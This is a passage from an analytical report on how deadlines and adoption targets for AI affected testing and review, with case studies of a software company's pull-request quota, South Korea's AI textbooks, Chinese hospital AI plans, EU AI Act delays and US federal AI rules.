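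An expiring budget, much like a subsidy with a final date such as the payments for electronic health records, can lead to purchases that the buyer would otherwise have postponed or skipped. But a federal agency could spend its money on furniture or building repairs, while a doctor who wanted the incentive payments had to buy one kind of product. Doctors and hospitals also knew their dates years ahead. A last-week rush as large as the federal one is therefore more likely where a government announces a subsidy late or gives a ministry one year to spend it.

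### A quota for programmers

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers, telling them to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code. Colleagues normally review it before someone merges it into the product, so code review is a form of pre-deployment evaluation.

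*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target, but only in the tenth month.

Output changed little at the date of the announcement. To measure the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after first using an AI tool, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. By April 2026, AI had raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level on the researchers' most cautious main estimate, less than the doubling in the raw data.

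The quota applied to everyone from the same day, so He and colleagues could not separate its effect from those of other changes across the company. Developers might have taken up the tools anyway, especially since much better AI models came out in the following months. The quota probably sped up adoption, but the size of its effect is unknown.

The easiest way to inflate the count to meet the quota would have been to split work into smaller pull requests. The developers do not seem to have done this, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. They were active on more days, 15.2 a month compared with 14.1 before, but this explains at most a fifth of the gain.

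Human review did not keep up. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because it had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Over the same period the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Applying the human shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

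| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a human who commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a human without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Human reviewers commented on more changes than before, so they were not neglecting their work. But nine times as many changes went in with no human review. Some of this was due to company policy, because late in the period the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Review was also light beforehand, with half of all changes already being approved without comment.

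When people did review AI-written code, they seem to have done so seriously. Those changes received about 9 per cent more human comments than the same developer's other changes in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to merging. Human review declined across the company's whole output, not mainly in AI-written code.

### What a revert rate can miss

When a merged change causes trouble, developers can undo it with another change, called a revert. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly as output doubled. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. This is decent evidence that code quality did not collapse, and it counts against the prediction that more output and less review must mean more broken software.

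An unchanged revert rate is weaker evidence that quality held steady, because a revert rate, like a count of incident reports, depends on how many faults people notice as well as how many there are. If the share of faulty changes doubled while the share of faults that developers caught and undid fell by half, the revert rate would stay the same. Thinner review could plausibly cause both, because fewer people would know the code well enough to recognise a fault.

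Some faults also never lead to a revert, because developers often repair a bug with a new change instead. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes, but He and colleagues had no data from the company's bug tracker and could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones. They also had no data on service failures or on how hard the new code will be to maintain. Problems caused by confusing code may take years to appear, and their data end ten months after the announcement.

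The company's quota counted output, which everyone could see, but set no target for careful review. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn against this arrangement in their theory of measurable work. But the company was better placed than a government that orders others to adopt a technology, because it owned the code, would bear much of the cost of its own faults and could drop the target at any time. It also had unlimited AI tools and many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. He and colleagues regard their estimates of the gain as an upper bound for the industry.

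They recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review, and how deeply, alongside any target for output, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review. A target only for how much code people review would achieve little, because an approval without comments counts as a review.

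## South Korea's AI textbooks

In January 2023 South Korea's education ministry announced that schools would start using AI textbooks in 2025, though publishers had not begun to write them. The ministry wanted software that would work out what each pupil had understood, recommend the next exercises, tutor them and show the teacher how the class was doing. It then planned on the assumption that every school would have to adopt the books. In January 2025, two months before lessons began, it made them voluntary for a year. In August, after one semester of use, the National Assembly, South Korea's parliament, removed their status as textbooks.

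### A date but no trial

In June 2023 the ministry explained its reasoning in *AI 디지털교과서 추진방안* (2023), its plan for the programme. It argued that one-to-one teaching works best, but that a teacher with dozens of pupils ends up teaching to the average one. It also hoped that families would spend less on private tuition. The textbooks would start in 2025 with maths, English, computer science, and Korean for pupils with special needs, and extend to other academic subjects by 2028. The ministry left out the two youngest grades and subjects such as music, art and physical education.

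The same ministry had introduced earlier digital textbooks much more slowly. Between 2014 and 2017, it tried out digital social studies and science textbooks in 296 research schools and checked their effects before extending them to ordinary schools from 2018. For the AI textbooks, it planned for a panel of about 880 teachers to start monitoring them in 2025, when pupils would already be using them.

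The earlier trial is the closest this case has to a baseline, because it shows what the ministry did when it gave itself time. The digital books still did not become popular. In 2022, only 13 per cent of pupils in the upper elementary grades, 15 per cent in middle schools and 9 per cent in high schools opened one. The ministry thought the digital books were too similar to the printed ones and expected AI to fix that.

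### Eighteen months instead of thirty-three

In January 2025 Kang Kyung-sook, a lawmaker who opposed the rollout, asked the education minister in parliament why the ministry had rushed. Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, reported the schedules that she compared:

| Stage | Print textbook | AI textbook | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 18 months | 12 months | One third |
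| Review | 9 months | 3 months | Two thirds |
| Preparation | 6 months | 3 months | Half |
| Total | 33 months | 18 months | 45 per cent |

Kang was not a neutral observer, but her figures fit the official dates. The ministry called for submissions on 31 August 2023, expected a final list of approved books by the end of November 2024 and needed them in classrooms in March 2025. At the pace of a print textbook, the books would have been ready at the end of May 2026. Because the school year starts in March, schools probably wouldn't have used them until 2027.

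Unlike the testers in the invented clinic programme, the Korean reviewers lost two thirds of their time before any work had fallen behind schedule, because the ministry set the launch date first and fitted the stages into the months left. The reviewers also had more to do than with a print book, since the ministry had split the review into separate parts for content and software.

Saving some of this time may have been harmless, because software doesn't need printing and the ministry planned to let publishers correct books after approval, subject to its sign-off on each change. The review was also a real check, since it turned some companies down and passed 76 titles from 12 applicants, according to Asia Economy's *Ministry of Education Postpones Full Introduction of AI Textbooks by One Year*.

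### What the state auditor found

In February 2025 the National Assembly asked the Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, to examine the programme. The board published its findings on 17 December, according to Asia Economy's *Board of Audit and Inspection*.

The board found that the ministry had settled on the AI textbooks in seven internal meetings, without outside opinions. The ministry then held 22 roundtables, forums and workshops around the publication of its plans in February and June 2023. But it did not ask pupils, parents or teachers whether or when to introduce the books, or whether to make them compulsory. The June plan did provide for workshops where they could propose designs.

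The ministry issued its call for submissions and general guidelines in August 2023, but publishers did not receive key documents such as the technical specifications until December. They had been building without them and had to redesign their systems. The board thought this risked delays and lower quality. By December, at least three of the twelve months for development had passed, leaving about nine to build to the actual standards, half the time a print textbook gets.

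The auditor also found that the ministry ran no pilot before the launch. A World Bank blog post, *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms*, lists prototype trials in selected schools as part of the evaluation framework the ministry was designing. The auditor's finding is better evidence of what happened because it rests on an inspection of the ministry.

The ministry did use the word "pilot" for a trial run just before the launch. Asia Economy's *AI Textbook Pilot Operation Date Changed Three Times* describes it as a technical check, in which teachers would make sure that the books worked and education offices would log in 200 test accounts at once to measure speed. It was planned for 22 January to 21 February 2025, but schools were slow to choose their books and the fee negotiations dragged on, so the ministry moved it to 17–28 February, cutting it from 31 days to 12.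 The run could catch a login failure but could not show whether the books helped anyone learn, and it left hardly any time to repair a serious fault before lessons began on 4 March.

Cost was another complaint. The ministry expected the provincial education offices to pay subscription fees of 336 billion won in 2025, rising to 1.07 trillion won in 2028, for a four-year total of 2.8 trillion won (about $2 billion). It did not consult the offices before telling them about this cost.

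The board made three requests to the education minister:

1. Run pilots to verify effectiveness and find problems when introducing a new type of textbook.
2. Set the technical standards before calling for submissions.
3. Review the funding, and consult the provincial offices properly, before starting projects that they will have to pay for.

These measures would have prevented most of what went wrong in 2023. As reported, though, none of them requires the ministry to hold back a launch if the pilot goes badly.

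### Adopted but not opened

The board also checked how much pupils used the books from March to the end of May 2025, excluding holidays. It looked only at schools that had chosen to adopt them, so use was probably higher than it would have been across all schools. On average across grades and subjects, 8.1 per cent of pupils used a book on more than ten days, about 32 per cent used one on one to ten days, and 60 per cent never logged in. First-year high school pupils showed the least interest, and 73 per cent of them never opened the English book.

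Using a core textbook on more than ten days is a low bar, since the period had roughly 60 school days and less than one day a week was enough. The publishers objected that schools had begun using the books in earnest only in May. If so, the bar was much higher, because May had about 20 school days and a pupil would have needed the book on more than half of them. A late start does less to explain the 60 per cent figure, since one login at any time in the three months would have counted.

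In late July the board surveyed 513 English and maths teachers at the adopting schools. Of these, 85.5 per cent had never used the AI textbook or had stopped, and 14.5 per cent were still using it. Among high school teachers, only 5.4 per cent were still using it. The most common reason for not using it, given by 53 per cent, was that it was just a digital version of the printed book and brought little benefit. The ministry had identified the same weakness in its older digital textbooks two years earlier. A one-semester pilot in a few dozen schools would probably have revealed it. However, parliament was about to vote on the books' status when the survey took place, and some teachers may have seen no point in persisting.

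None of these figures measures learning. Rest of World reported that pupils, teachers and parents complained of factual errors, technical faults that delayed lessons, privacy risks and extra work, but these complaints can't show how common the problems were.

Adoption rates were a poor measure of how much pupils used the books. The lawmaker Baek Seung-ah told a parliamentary inspection that 98.9 per cent of schools in the city of Daegu took up the books in the first semester, against an average of 29.5 per cent elsewhere. Judged by adoption alone, Daegu would have been the ministry's greatest success. But Jin (2025), in *대구 AIDT 채택률 1위 '강제 논란'*, reports that, also according to Baek, 99 per cent of the city's pupils had accounts but only 14 per cent of those in the third grade, 12 per cent in the first year of middle school and 7 per cent in the first year of high school logged in. Baek suspected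 that the education office had put pressure on schools.

After the ministry gave up making the textbooks compulsory, it applied a milder pressure of its own. It said it would consider adoption rates when assigning support staff to the regions, according to Asia Economy's *If AI Textbook Adoption Rate Is Low, Special Support Cut?* That is reasonable if the staff are there to help with the textbooks, but it also gave regional officials a reason to push adoption rates up.

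### The case for the textbooks

In October 2024 the heads of the provincial education offices asked the ministry to slow down. The minister, Lee Ju-ho, was open to adjusting the later subjects but not the 2025 start. According to Asia Economy's *Lee Ju-ho "Plan to Prepare AI Digital Textbook Curriculum Adjustment Proposal"*, he argued that the approved publishers would be final by the end of November and that digital textbooks in English, maths and computer science had already been "widely verified worldwide". The second reason is weak, because studies of other products in other countries are limited evidence about 76 new Korean titles. A month later the ministry postponed social studies and science, which Lee said needed more inspection.

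Kim Cha-myung, an elementary school teacher near Seoul, told Rest of World that the books saved time, helped struggling pupils and had game-like exercises that children enjoyed. But he thought the programme failed because "everything was rushed", and that the ministry should have tested the books and then expanded gradually. Lee Hyun-joon, a high school maths teacher, thought the books were poor quality and that the publishers had clearly put them together in a hurry.

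In a survey by the Korea Textbook Association and the publishers, more than 75 per cent of teachers who actively used the books thought them useful, compared with less than half of those who did not use them (Choi, 2025, *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"*). The industry concluded that many critics had never tried the product. But teachers who disliked it may have stopped using it, and so no longer counted as active users. If both surveys describe the same kind of teacher, about 11 in every 100 teachers at the adopting schools (75 per cent of the auditor's 14.5 per cent) were satisfied regular users.

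In Asia Economy's *AI Textbooks Redefined as 'Educational Materials'*, the head of Chunjae Textbook made the publishers' best argument, asking for another year of verification and improvement before any decision on the books' status. About a third of schools were using the books and could have been compared with the rest, so the voluntary year could have become the pilot that the ministry had skipped. However, schools that volunteer differ from those that don't.

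### The change of government

A different explanation for the collapse is politics. The textbooks were a flagship policy of President Yoon Suk Yeol, who tried to impose martial law in December 2024 and lost office in April 2025. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, had campaigned on stripping the books of their textbook status. Lee's Democratic Party had already passed a similar bill before any class had used the books, but the acting president vetoed it. The party passed the new version alone on 4 August 2025, about two months after Lee's election, according to *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (Choi, 2025). The amended law defines textbooks as printed books or e-books, which excludes learning software. Schools must adopt textbooks, and the state pays for them, while other teaching material is optional and has no guaranteed state funding.

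Politics surely explains when and how the programme ended. It also did some damage earlier, when the quarrel over the books' legal status stalled the fee negotiations in the last weeks of preparation. But it does not explain all of the programme's problems. Yoon's own minister was still in charge when the ministry stopped requiring schools to use the books in January 2025, although he acted under pressure from the opposition. About two thirds of schools then declined the books, and in the schools that accepted them, most pupils never opened them.

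The lack of a pilot also made the programme easier to end. Its supporters had no results from Korean classrooms to show a hostile parliament, and could only ask for more time. Ko Min-jung, a Democratic Party lawmaker, had wanted the ministry to verify pilot projects before deciding, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down AI education*. After her party took power, it acted before the voluntary year was over.

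In June 2025 the reviewing bodies began certifying the books for 2026 and charged publishers tens of millions of won in fees, although the new president had promised to end the books' textbook status. Asia Economy's *President Pledged 'Educational Material', Ministry Begins 'Certification'* reported that the vice minister told parliament the ministry's schedule was "proceeding as announced last year".

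### Publishers without a captive market

In October 2023 the ministry told publishers that all schools would have to adopt the books, and they invested accordingly. Development cost about 3 billion won per subject, and the industry puts its total spending at 800 billion won. When the ministry made the books voluntary, one company's representative predicted that very few schools would choose them. That forecast was too pessimistic, but it shows how much the business case had depended on the mandate. After the law changed, the share of schools using the books fell from 37 per cent to 19 per cent.

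More than ten publishers sued the ministry for 200 billion won in June 2026, according to Hong's *AI textbook project backed by 1.4 trillion won in public funds* (2026). The 1.4 trillion won is the auditor's total for public spending on preparations from 2023 to 2025. Publishers had already filed a constitutional complaint, which will take at least two years. In July 2026 a court dismissed their earlier suit against the switch to voluntary use, and they considered an appeal, according to Edaily's *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하* (2026). Companies have cut jobs, and in late November 2026 they were still holding back on hiring and new projects, according to Park's *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* (2026).

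If the publishers win damages, later governments will find it more expensive to back out of a mandate once vendors have invested. A 2024 pilot in a few hundred schools would have cost far less than 200 billion won, and the ministry could have revised its plan before promising publishers a national market.

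## AI adoption targets in China and the European Union

China and the European Union have set percentage targets for whole economies, whereas South Korea set a date for one kind of product in a few school subjects. China wants AI devices and software in use almost everywhere by 2030, and the EU wants three quarters of its firms to use AI, cloud computing or data analysis by then. Neither target requires anyone to buy a particular product or carries a fine for firms that don't adopt the technology, so any pressure on testing has to come indirectly, for example through officials who want good numbers to report.

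### What "over 70 per cent" counts

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" guideline for bringing AI into science, industry, consumption, public well-being, government and international cooperation. Its targets are for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (software that carries out tasks with little supervision) to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025).

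The State Council did not specify whether the 70 per cent rate refers to people, households, firms or devices sold. Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated the guideline, takes it to mean 70 per cent of the people in China. The devices the State Council lists include connected cars, phones and computers with built-in AI, robots, smart homes and wearables.

The choice of measure makes a big difference. Suppose that in 2027, 75 per cent of adults own a phone with a built-in assistant, 40 per cent have used an agent in the past month, and 20 per cent of firms run one. China would have met its 70 per cent target on the first measure, but missed it by 30 points on the second and 50 on the third. If phones count, China could reach the target as people replace their old ones, without any hospital or factory having to hurry. If officials have to choose their own measure, they will probably choose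 whatever is easiest to count, such as the number of sites where a system is installed.

### How a national figure reaches a clinic

The guideline instructs every region and department to adapt the policy to local conditions and to "ensure tangible results". The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, coordinates the work. In an interview that Geopolitechs also translated, one of its officials promised to introduce AI in phases, starting where it was most mature and useful, and to avoid superficial or herd-like behaviour, so the planners evidently saw a rush as a real possibility.

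On 20 October 2025, within two months of the State Council's guideline, the National Health Commission and four other agencies signed a plan for AI in health care that cites the guideline as its basis. They made it public on 4 November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025), and addressed it to the provincial authorities. The Xinjiang region then wrote its own plan, *自治区鼓励推动“人工智能+医疗卫生”建设应用发展实施方案（2026-2028年）*, which cites the national one and calls for large-scale use of AI diagnosis, image analysis and decision support in medical institutions by 2028, and for routine use in local clinics.

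Shanghai Municipality (2025) published a three-year plan for medical AI in March 2025, before these targets were set. National authorities had already listed 84 uses for AI in health care in November 2024, according to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm Fangda Partners.

Chinese hospitals are under less financial pressure to adopt AI than American hospitals were to adopt new technology after 2009, because they cannot charge patients separately for AI-aided diagnosis. Managers told Xinhua's Dong Xiaohong in July 2026 that a system can cost millions of yuan to develop, and that hospitals which cannot recover the cost treat it as an optional extra. Some small clinics said that the running costs deterred them. The health plan calls for new pricing and payment policies, so this restraint may not last.

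### The health plan and its evaluation duties

The National Health Commission (2025) and its partners set goals for two dates:

| | By 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance for doctors in local clinics | Widespread use | Close to full coverage |
| AI in larger hospitals | Widespread use of decision support for particular diseases and specialties | Routine use of image analysis and decision support |
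| Standards for AI in health care | No goal | Largely complete |

The last row is the most worrying because the standards are due in the same year as full coverage and three years after widespread use. Most clinics could therefore have their systems before the government has finished deciding what a good system is. A draft standard may be enough to test against, and the agencies may finish the important standards early, but the timetable doesn't require them to.

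The plan commits the agencies to group AI products by user, purpose and risk, and to write assessment standards for each group. The agencies also want to register medical language models with the government, check how they perform, and monitor them for quality of care and privacy. They will build national pilot centres where developers can try out applications. But the plan gives no date for the assessment standards, and it does not require a system to pass a test before a hospital uses it. It also calls for "optimising" the review of AI applications, which could mean improving it or speeding it up. It ends by calling for publicity and guidance to prevent disorderly competition and waste.

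China does have a test gate for some of this software. Chambers explains that AI software that meets the legal definition of a medical device needs registration before sale. If the algorithm is not yet well established and the software helps doctors make decisions, it falls into the strictest of the device classes. The developer must then:

- evaluate the product clinically, through trials or published evidence, unless the rules exempt it;
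- disclose its training data and performance figures to the regulator;
- monitor harmful events after sale and recall the product if necessary;
- keep any self-learning function switched off, or use it only for research, until the regulator has approved it.

A product that goes through this process has had much more scrutiny than Epic's sepsis alert had when American hospitals began using it. Outside the device rules, however, there is no dedicated system for monitoring medical AI. Fangda's lawyers found penalties for using unregistered AI software, but no publicly reported recall or warning specific to AI in health care.

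### The DeepSeek rush of early 2025

The best data on how Chinese hospitals test AI predate both plans. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model that anyone could download for free and run on their own computers, so hospitals could use it without sending patients' records to an outside company.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals up to late June 2025. They found 58 DeepSeek deployments in 48 hospitals. Sixty per cent were meant to help with diagnosis and 40 per cent to recommend treatments or drugs. Safer uses included writing notes (50 per cent) and arranging appointments (48 per cent).

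The dates show how little time there was for testing:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases its model |
| 10 February | The first of the 100 hospitals puts it to use |
| 28 February | The first study of its performance in health care appears |
| 10 March | 33 of the hospitals have 37 deployments |
| 29 March | Experts publish a consensus on how hospitals should deploy it |
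| August | The State Council sets the AI Plus targets |
| November | The health plan appears |

The entries from January to 10 March come from Jiang and colleagues. The Shenzhen health commission's *《医学人工智能治理综合评价指标体系》解读* describes the expert consensus, which a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences convened. The first hospital was using the model 26 days after its release, and the guidance on deploying it came almost seven weeks after that.

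Jiang and colleagues report that hospitals clearly stated they had carried out an assessment beforehand for 21 of the 58 deployments (36.2 per cent). Hospitals gave results for 13 deployments (22.4 per cent) and identified risks and countermeasures for 5 (8.6 per cent). No hospital explained which cases it had used or how it had calculated its scores. Twelve of the 13 published results were accuracy figures and one was a response time. One hospital, Fudan University's children's hospital, reported using an evaluation framework to monitor the model in use, but gave no details.

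The hospitals' scores were also higher than those in published research:

| Task | Accuracy reported by hospitals | Accuracy in published studies |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 90–100% | 62–89% against a known answer; 76–93% when experts judged |
| Treatment and drug advice | 85–95% | 64–87% |

This gap doesn't prove that the hospitals exaggerated. They may have used the model on easier cases or tuned it for particular tasks, but nobody can tell without knowing their methods. The research was not strong either. Its median test used 21 cases, and a model that gets 19 of 21 right could have a true accuracy from about 70 to 99 per cent. Zhang et al. (2026) judged the wider evidence on DeepSeek in medicine to be mostly low-quality and based on simulations. None of the 27 studies in the 2025 review tested a system as a hospital had installed it, so these systems had no published external validation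 like the one that exposed the faults in Epic's alert.

Hospitals also said less about risk. Researchers warned of inappropriate recommendations in 13 of the 27 studies, while hospitals mentioned this risk for one of the 58 deployments.

If a hospital's website doesn't mention testing, that is weak evidence that none took place, because hospitals use these pages for publicity and might not think two weeks of trying the model on old cases worth announcing. The 36.2 per cent is therefore a minimum. It can't be compared with the 61 per cent of American hospitals with predictive models that reported checking them for accuracy, because those hospitals were asked directly in a survey. Jiang and colleagues recognise that some testing may have gone unreported, but argue that most hospitals had too little time between the model's release and deployment to test thoroughly. That is convincing for the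 37 deployments made within eight weeks of release, but less so for the 21 that came later.

An announcement also doesn't prove that a system is used much. *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, which translates Chinese writing on AI, takes its title from a less enthusiastic view of DeepSeek's spread. If few doctors use the system, it needs less testing, but the publicity is misleading in a different way because it suggests wider use.

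### "Too fast, too soon"

Researchers in China, including the ophthalmologist Wong Tien Yin of Tsinghua University, asked in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025 whether hospitals were adopting DeepSeek "too fast, too soon". Shen reports in *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'* that by early March at least 300 hospitals were using DeepSeek's models for diagnosis or decision support.

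They argue that the model can do harm whether or not doctors trust it, unless it is right often enough to justify its use. It can produce plausible but false statements, and some doctors will trust it too much, which leads to wrong diagnoses or biased treatment. Careful doctors will check everything, which takes time that a patient in an emergency may not have. The paper also argues that running the model on a hospital's own computers protects patients' data from outside companies but makes each hospital responsible for security, and many hospitals lack comprehensive cybersecurity systems.

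The article is a warning and gives no count of injured patients. Its strongest point is that there was no established procedure to follow. Wong told The Wire China that the whole process of training, evaluating, testing and monitoring a medical model "has not been clearly defined". A conscientious hospital in February 2025 would therefore have had to devise its own test.

This rush came before the national targets existed, so they did not cause it. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to the model's low cost and to competitive pressure, amplified by social media, not to look technologically backward. They also point out that Chinese rules apply mainly to the companies that supply AI and place few direct constraints on the hospitals that use it. Officials had been encouraging medical AI for years, so the government had some influence on the hospitals, but the figures show how much testing leading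 hospitals disclosed without a target to meet. Measuring the effect of the targets would require repeating the count for systems installed since November 2025 and comparing the two.

### A year under the targets

No comparable count of testing after the targets seems to exist. The official figures measure installation. CCTV News's *国家卫生健康委：基层医疗卫生机构已开展19项智能应用* (2026) reports that by August 2026, AI decision support for general practitioners had reached 900 counties and districts in 28 provinces, plus 21 districts in the four biggest municipalities. That is about a third of China's roughly 2,850 counties and districts. The figure does not show how many clinics in a county have the software or how often doctors use it. Adoption can be high while use is low, as with South Korea's digital textbooks in the city of Daegu, where adoption was nearly full but few pupils logged in.

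Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) describes results from the city of Wuxi, where residents answered an AI questionnaire, models picked out those at high risk, and 49 medical institutions screened them for cancer. The city's health commission said the AI had significantly improved detection, because doctors found liver and lung cancers at much higher rates in this group than in the general population. But a group chosen for its high risk will have more cancer than the general population regardless of how doctors examine it. To show that the AI helped, the city would need to compare it with an older way of choosing whom to screen, such as asking about age and smoking.

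Several Chinese bodies have since tried to limit how doctors use AI. In June 2026 a national standards committee circulated a draft security guide under which doctors would have to review and confirm every AI diagnosis or treatment plan. Patients would have to be told how far AI is involved and could refuse it, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). In August, Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026) reported ethical rules for research on AI image analysis, which bar researchers from treating AI output as a final diagnosis and from exaggerating a model's performance.

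These limits rely on the doctor to catch the system's mistakes. American records vendors relied on the same idea when they called doctors and nurses "learned intermediaries." In both cases, unlike a test before deployment, the safeguard depends on the user's skill. The village doctors whom the plan is mainly meant to help may be the least able to notice a wrong suggestion.

China may now require such a test. According to ITA's *Newsletter Healthcare* (2026), from the Italian trade office in Beijing, the National Health Commission issued rules in August 2026 that require rigorous clinical validation before any AI system may help doctors diagnose. Hospitals would also need independent ethics committees to review software updates. If this is right, the commission added the testing requirement that its 2025 plan lacked after a third of the country's counties already had the software. The report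 deserves caution, however, because it is only a short notice. Xinhua's longer account of the rollout, published in late October, mentions the 2025 plan and its 2030 goal but no validation rule. In July, Zhang Hongying, who heads pathology at a leading hospital in Chengdu, was still asking for trial regions with rules for clinical entry and a proper testing platform, Dong reported.

Rebecca Arcesati of the German research institute MERICS thinks China's leaders expect AI to fix a health system that has long been short of money. She thinks it is too early to tell how this will turn out (MERICS, *Fusion of AI and healthcare shows China is bullish*).

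### Europe's 75 per cent

The EU's Digital Decade Policy Programme, a 2022 law, sets a target for at least 75 per cent of EU enterprises to use one or more of cloud computing, big data and AI by 2030. National governments draw up plans for reaching the target, and firms face no penalty for not adopting the technologies.

A firm counts towards the EU's 75 per cent target if it uses any one of the three technologies, so a bakery that keeps its accounts in online software counts as much as a recruitment agency that ranks applicants with AI. In principle, the EU could reach the target without one more firm using AI. But AI use is growing quickly. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 13.5 per cent of firms with ten or more staff used AI in 2024 and 20 per cent did in 2025.

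The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead sets conditions for AI that could do serious harm. Its "high-risk" category covers listed uses, such as choosing whom to hire, judging loan applicants, marking exams and some police work. It also covers AI used as a safety part in products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices and lifts.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to test them before sale, using measures and thresholds the makers have set in advance. They must also manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and report serious incidents. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the maker judges its own compliance and signs a declaration, much as makers of electronic logging devices for American trucks do. An outside body checks some biometric systems and products that already needed an outside check.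 The Act would strengthen testing even for self-certified systems, because few EU rules had previously required vendors of hiring software to show that it worked.

### The testing duties that moved

In October 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, launched a strategy to speed up the use of AI, backed by about €1 billion. Six weeks later it proposed postponing the duties on high-risk AI systems as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. In 2026, the year the first of these duties were due to begin, the European Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed new dates.

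| | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Target of 75 per cent of firms | 2030 | 2030 | None |

EU lawmakers moved the date for the testing but not the adoption target, which would take a separate law to change. Germany's health ministry and the US Congress had both moved an adoption date when the testing or the equipment was not ready.

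The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A firm that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the Act. Without one, it has to work out for itself what counts as sufficient accuracy or adequate data. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver by spring 2025, but they had not finished. Some member states had also been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. The worry about late standards was reasonable, since Korean publishers had lost a quarter of their development time because the ministry sent them the technical specifications late. Industry also wanted a delay, and in July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause.

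The Commission first proposed that the duties begin six months after it confirmed that the standards and guidance were ready for the listed uses, and twelve months after for regulated products, with the dates in the table as the latest possible start. This would have linked the duty to test to the availability of testing standards. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates because firms can plan around them. If the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same choice in 2027.

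More than 120 civil society groups criticized the whole package in November 2025 as a historic rollback of digital rights. They object that the delay makes people whom an algorithm turns down for a job or a loan wait another 16 months for protection the EU had already promised. Firms that prepared for August 2026 have also paid for compliance earlier than competitors that did nothing, which gives firms a reason to wait next time.

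The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its duties begin, until their makers change the design significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Delaying the start date by 16 months therefore extends the exemption to more untested products. For example, a vendor planning to launch a recruitment program in early 2028 could launch it in November 2027 instead, and that version could stay outside the duties for as long as its design stayed broadly the same. The testing deadline thus gives vendors a reason to rush and then to avoid major improvements. How many will do so is unclear, because software that uses AI is changing so fast that a version left unchanged since 2027 may be hard to sell two years later.

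The delay matters less for medical devices, because EU device law already requires an outside body to examine most software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients. There is no evidence that the 75 per cent target caused the delay. The Commission gave other reasons, and most firms that count towards the target will never sell or use a high-risk system. But both policies are meant to help European firms adopt AI faster, and the EU pushed back the Act's timetable when it conflicted with that goal.

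## AI deadlines in the US government

While the EU was putting off its testing duties, American civilian agencies had until 3 April 2026 to test their riskiest AI systems or stop using them. The Pentagon instead set a deadline for fielding, and aimed to have new AI models ready for its staff within 30 days of their public release. A civilian agency that has not finished testing a system should therefore switch it off, while a military official whose tests run late is delaying a delivery.

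### Test it or switch it off

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees federal agencies, set the civilian rule in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually known as memo M-25-21. Most of the memo promotes adoption. It required agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles and to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days, and it required the larger ones to publish an AI strategy within 180 days. It also gave agencies 365 days to put safeguards around "high-impact" AI.

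A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB listed uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, judging who can keep a benefit, identifying criminal suspects and screening job applicants. A program that scores benefit claims would count if officials largely follow the score, even if a human signs each decision, but one that only drafts letters to claimants probably would not.

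For each high-impact system, an agency must:

1. test it before deployment in a way that reflects real use;
2. write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights, have a colleague who did not work on the system review it, and get an official to sign for the risk;
3. monitor it for harm and for changes in performance;
4. train the people who operate it;
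5. keep suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
6. give people affected by its decisions a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
7. let users and the public send in comments.

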